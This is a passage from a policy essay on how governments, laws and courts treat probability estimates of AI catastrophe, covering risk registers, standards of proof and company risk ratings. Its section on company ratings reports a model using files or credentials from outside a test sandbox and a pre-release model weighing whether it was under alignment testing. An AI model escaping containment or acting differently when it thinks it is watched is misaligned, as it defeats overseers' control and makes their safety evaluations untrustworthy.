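The contributors do use forecasts for AI's capabilities, and they present four scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to accelerating progress. They say governments face an "evidence dilemma," because acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed. The description is fair, but a minister can't tell from it how much evidence is enough to justify acting, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

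The statement about current systems also goes out of date quickly, because it rests on evidence published before December 2025. At that time, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. By May 2026, METR was reporting that they could complete tasks that take a person about three hours.

Some researchers have replaced probability with a different scale. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that most experimental studies of the relevant capabilities don't discuss probabilities at all. It rates scenarios by the direction and quality of the evidence:

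| Quality of evidence | Evidence supports the risk | Evidence is against the risk |
|---|---|---|
| High | highly plausible | highly implausible |
| Low | weakly plausible | weakly implausible |

It rates loss of control "weakly plausible". On this view, weak evidence justifies policies that produce more evidence, such as outside risk assessments and incident reporting. That is sensible for cheap measures, but the scale doesn't help with the $200 billion rule, because people who put the risk at 0.01% and at 10% could both accept "weakly plausible". Better methods may come, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities.

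### Britain's risk register

The British government puts numbers on unprecedented events. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) scores each risk by the chance that a "reasonable worst-case scenario" happens at least once within two years for malicious acts, or within five years for everything else. The scores fall into five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the latest edition covers 95 risks. It puts the chance of a pandemic that makes up to half the population ill at 5–25%.

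The UK government gives AI no such score. It classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-running problem like climate change, and assesses it separately. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* explains that the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes the usual probabilistic methods less effective. The section on AI's future discusses disinformation, malicious users, job losses and an arms race, but gives no likelihoods for them.

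This classification suits the gradual loss of jobs but not an AI that escapes its developer's control on a particular day, since the government defines acute risks as discrete events that need an emergency response. Asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include loss of control, Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the science department's own AI risk register already includes it, but gave no probability.

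The table shows roughly where some well-known estimates would fall if the government scored AI the way it scores floods. We assume that the risk is the same every year.

| Estimate | Chance over five years | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.03% | below 0.2% |
| AI experts: 3% by 2100 | 0.21% | 0.2–1% |
| Evan Hubinger: over 10% in ten years | over 5% | at least 5–25% |

Hubinger's estimate would put human extinction in at least as high a band as the pandemic. The experts' estimate would put it much lower, and the table probably overstates their figure, because they expected most of the danger to come later. Their median for extinction by 2030 was 0.02%, which belongs in the lowest band. A danger can therefore get the lowest score on a five-year register even though the same experts put it at 3% over the century, and a minister who saw only that score might not start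 preparing in time.

The impact scale has a similar limit. Its top band starts at just over 1,000 deaths, so extinction would score the same as an industrial disaster that killed 1,001 people.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that the British system excludes AI scenarios by design. It requires a likelihood, covers only the next few years and, they report, leaves out anything rarer than once in 100,000 years. That cutoff would not exclude AI extinction on either group's estimate, because at a constant rate the experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,400 per year and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 19,000. The obstacles are instead the short period and the chronic label.

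Researchers in Australia have tried the British method on AI. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) reports that 64 experts put the chance of a harmful loss of control within five years at 10–20%, and compares this risk with a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. But the experts were estimating the chance of more than nine deaths or $20 million in damage, a threshold far too low for the 10–20% to be quoted as a p(doom). The British figure for a pandemic is the chance of a national catastrophe.

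### What laws ask for

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) have to estimate the probability and severity of harm from systemic risks, which include loss of control. They may give a percentage range, but they may also use a word such as "moderate", or combine an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact. The Code therefore doesn't require estimates that can be compared with a break-even figure or with another company's estimate.

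In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress told officials to report expert estimates of the likelihood of global catastrophes over the next 30 years, with separate estimates for each threat where these were feasible and credible. That condition lets officials omit the separate estimates whenever experts disagree. RAND's 2024 assessment under the act covers AI alongside pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and discusses AI mostly in qualitative terms.

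Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point to two more American texts that deal with loss of control. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department evaluate how likely loss of control is. California's SB 53 covers "foreseeable and material" risks of catastrophe and leaves companies, and eventually courts, to decide how probable a risk must be to meet that description.

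The United Nations' scientific panel on AI also used words, warning in The Express Tribune's account that unchecked progress "may" pose catastrophic risks.

### What a court would have to believe

Some proposals use a standard of proof instead of a probability. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that Anthropic had been circulating a draft AI safety bill in Congress (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

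Those words could imply very different probabilities. In most civil cases, a party has to show that its claim is more likely than not, a probability above 50%. If the claim is that a catastrophe *will happen*, the government would lose even if the judge accepted Hinton's 10% to 20%. If the claim is that a serious *risk exists*, the judge has to be more than 50% sure that it does, but the probability of catastrophe can be well below 50%.

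The Supreme Court took the second approach in a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes cancer. The lead opinion held that regulators had to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk. It suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. Those odds were for an individual, and a court might accept a lower figure when everyone could die, though no precedent requires it to.

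We can compare these readings with a cost-benefit test. Suppose blocking a model for a year would cost $100 billion and remove all the risk from that model. If the catastrophe would cost $4,400 trillion, as in the running example, the government should block the model if its chance of causing the catastrophe is above 1 in 44,000.

| Test for blocking the model | Probability of catastrophe needed |
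|---|---|
| Catastrophe is more likely than not | over 50% |
| The risk is significant, using the benzene opinion's example | about 0.1% |
| Expected benefit exceeds cost | over 0.0023% |

The strictest test requires a probability about 22,000 times as high as the most permissive one.

The word "imminent" makes the standard even harder to meet. If the experts' 3% by 2100 were spread evenly, the chance of extinction in the next month from all AI systems together would be about 0.003%. Hubinger's 10% over a decade comes to about 0.09% a month. If "imminent" meant within a month, a government couldn't meet even the benzene standard with these figures. It would need evidence about the particular model, such as evidence that the model had copied itself out of a test environment. Courts don't always read the word so narrowly. In a 1996 case about contaminated soil, the Supreme Court said that a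 threat must exist now but that its effects may come later. On that reading, a dangerous model already in use could count as an imminent threat even if the catastrophe were years away.

There is a good case for a strict standard on when governments can block a model. A government that could block any model with a 1 in 44,000 chance of causing a catastrophe could probably block every advanced model, since nobody can prove the risk is lower than that. Officials could also use the power against companies they dislike. But a strict standard works badly when the harm is irreversible and the evidence may arrive late, because a model might escape before the government could prove that it was about to.

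When nobody can establish the probability, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. Anthropic's draft puts that burden on the government, so the model stays on the market. A licensing law that required developers to show their models were safe would put it on them, and the model would stay off the market. Two countries could accept the same evidence and reach opposite results, so who bears the burden may matter more than any figure the experts offer.

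A law could set different standards for different orders. A 30-day halt would cost about $8 billion in the example, so a court could reasonably allow one on weaker evidence than it would require for a permanent ban. American judges normally grant even a temporary order only if irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible, so Congress would have to state a lower standard explicitly if it wanted one.

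### When a company says "low"

AI companies also describe risk in words. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its model Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Part of the evidence came from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for an earlier model, Mythos 5.

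That is an improvement, but nobody can calculate a probability of catastrophe from the 3.1% without knowing what the model would do after getting out. The tests also may not show how the model behaves in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version considered whether it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

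Some ratings, such as OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber risk, describe what a model can do rather than how likely anyone is to use it for an attack. A "low" rating could mean a probability below 5% at one company and below 0.01% at another. A government that receives one should ask what range of probabilities the company means, over what period, and whether anyone outside the company has checked the rating.

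### Whether a p(doom) has changed a decision

No government is known to have made a decision because of a stated p(doom). Nothing suggests that the US Federal Trade Commission acted on Lina Khan's estimate of 15% while she led it. In the nearest cases, politicians drew attention to the risk. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted to the European Parliament a statement in which AI researchers and executives called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority without giving a probability. Bernie Sanders convened his briefing for senators after Hubinger's 10% estimate had spread widely, but Jacob Coxon's warning, which gave no number, spread at the same time.

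Probability estimates may influence government decisions in private. The public learned only afterwards what percentages President Obama's advisers had given him about Osama bin Laden. Officials also have plenty of figures available. *Global perspective AI incident management risks responses and gaps*, a set of slides on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, presents ratings of AI harms by more than 270 experts, though hosting the slides doesn't show that NIST used the ratings.

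The evidence that probability estimates influence decisions is stronger for asteroids than for AI. In January 2025 the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth passed 1%, and an international network of astronomers issued a formal warning because it had agreed beforehand to do so at that level. For AI, there is no agreed probability that triggers a response, and no measurement that could show when the risk had reached one.

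### Why officials avoid numbers

Publishing a probability exposes officials to blame whether or not they act. A minister who announces a 3% risk and does nothing will look reckless if the catastrophe begins. One who responds with a rule costing $200 billion will look foolish to many voters if nothing happens, even though a 3% estimate makes that the likely outcome. The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* called the combined risk "significant", a vaguer word that officials can defend in either case.

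Some reasons for not giving an official figure are better than self-protection. Whoever set the figure would have to favour one group of experts over another or average their estimates, and the experts' records don't yet show which group is right. People might also misread the figure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. Readers could take that as a forecast of doom, though the paper's examples of catastrophic harm include a loss of $100 billion as well as a million deaths. At $13 million per life, the deaths would be 130 times as bad as the financial loss.

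Avoiding numbers also has drawbacks. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) explains that every risk in Britain's national assessment is assigned to a department that has to plan for it. The plan lists AI among longer-term challenges, mainly because of its effects on the economy, jobs and social trust. Mengesha and colleagues found that nobody in government is clearly responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require across departments.

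Unstated probabilities can also be inconsistent without anyone noticing. Suppose one department rejects the $200 billion rule but agrees it would remove a tenth of the risk. If it decides by expected costs and benefits, it must think the risk is below 0.045%. Another department spends $1 billion on a shutdown system that would remove a hundred-thousandth of the risk. By the same reasoning, it must think the risk is above 2.3%. If both departments had to write down their estimates, the finance ministry could ask why they differ by a factor of at least 50.

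A government can avoid this without settling on one number. The British register's charts already include lines that show how uncertain each score is. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, the line could run from the superforecasters' 0.01% in the XPT to the 1% that LEAP's median expert gave if AI progress is rapid. That line would cover the two lowest bands. A second entry could show how much higher the same forecasters put the risk by 2050.
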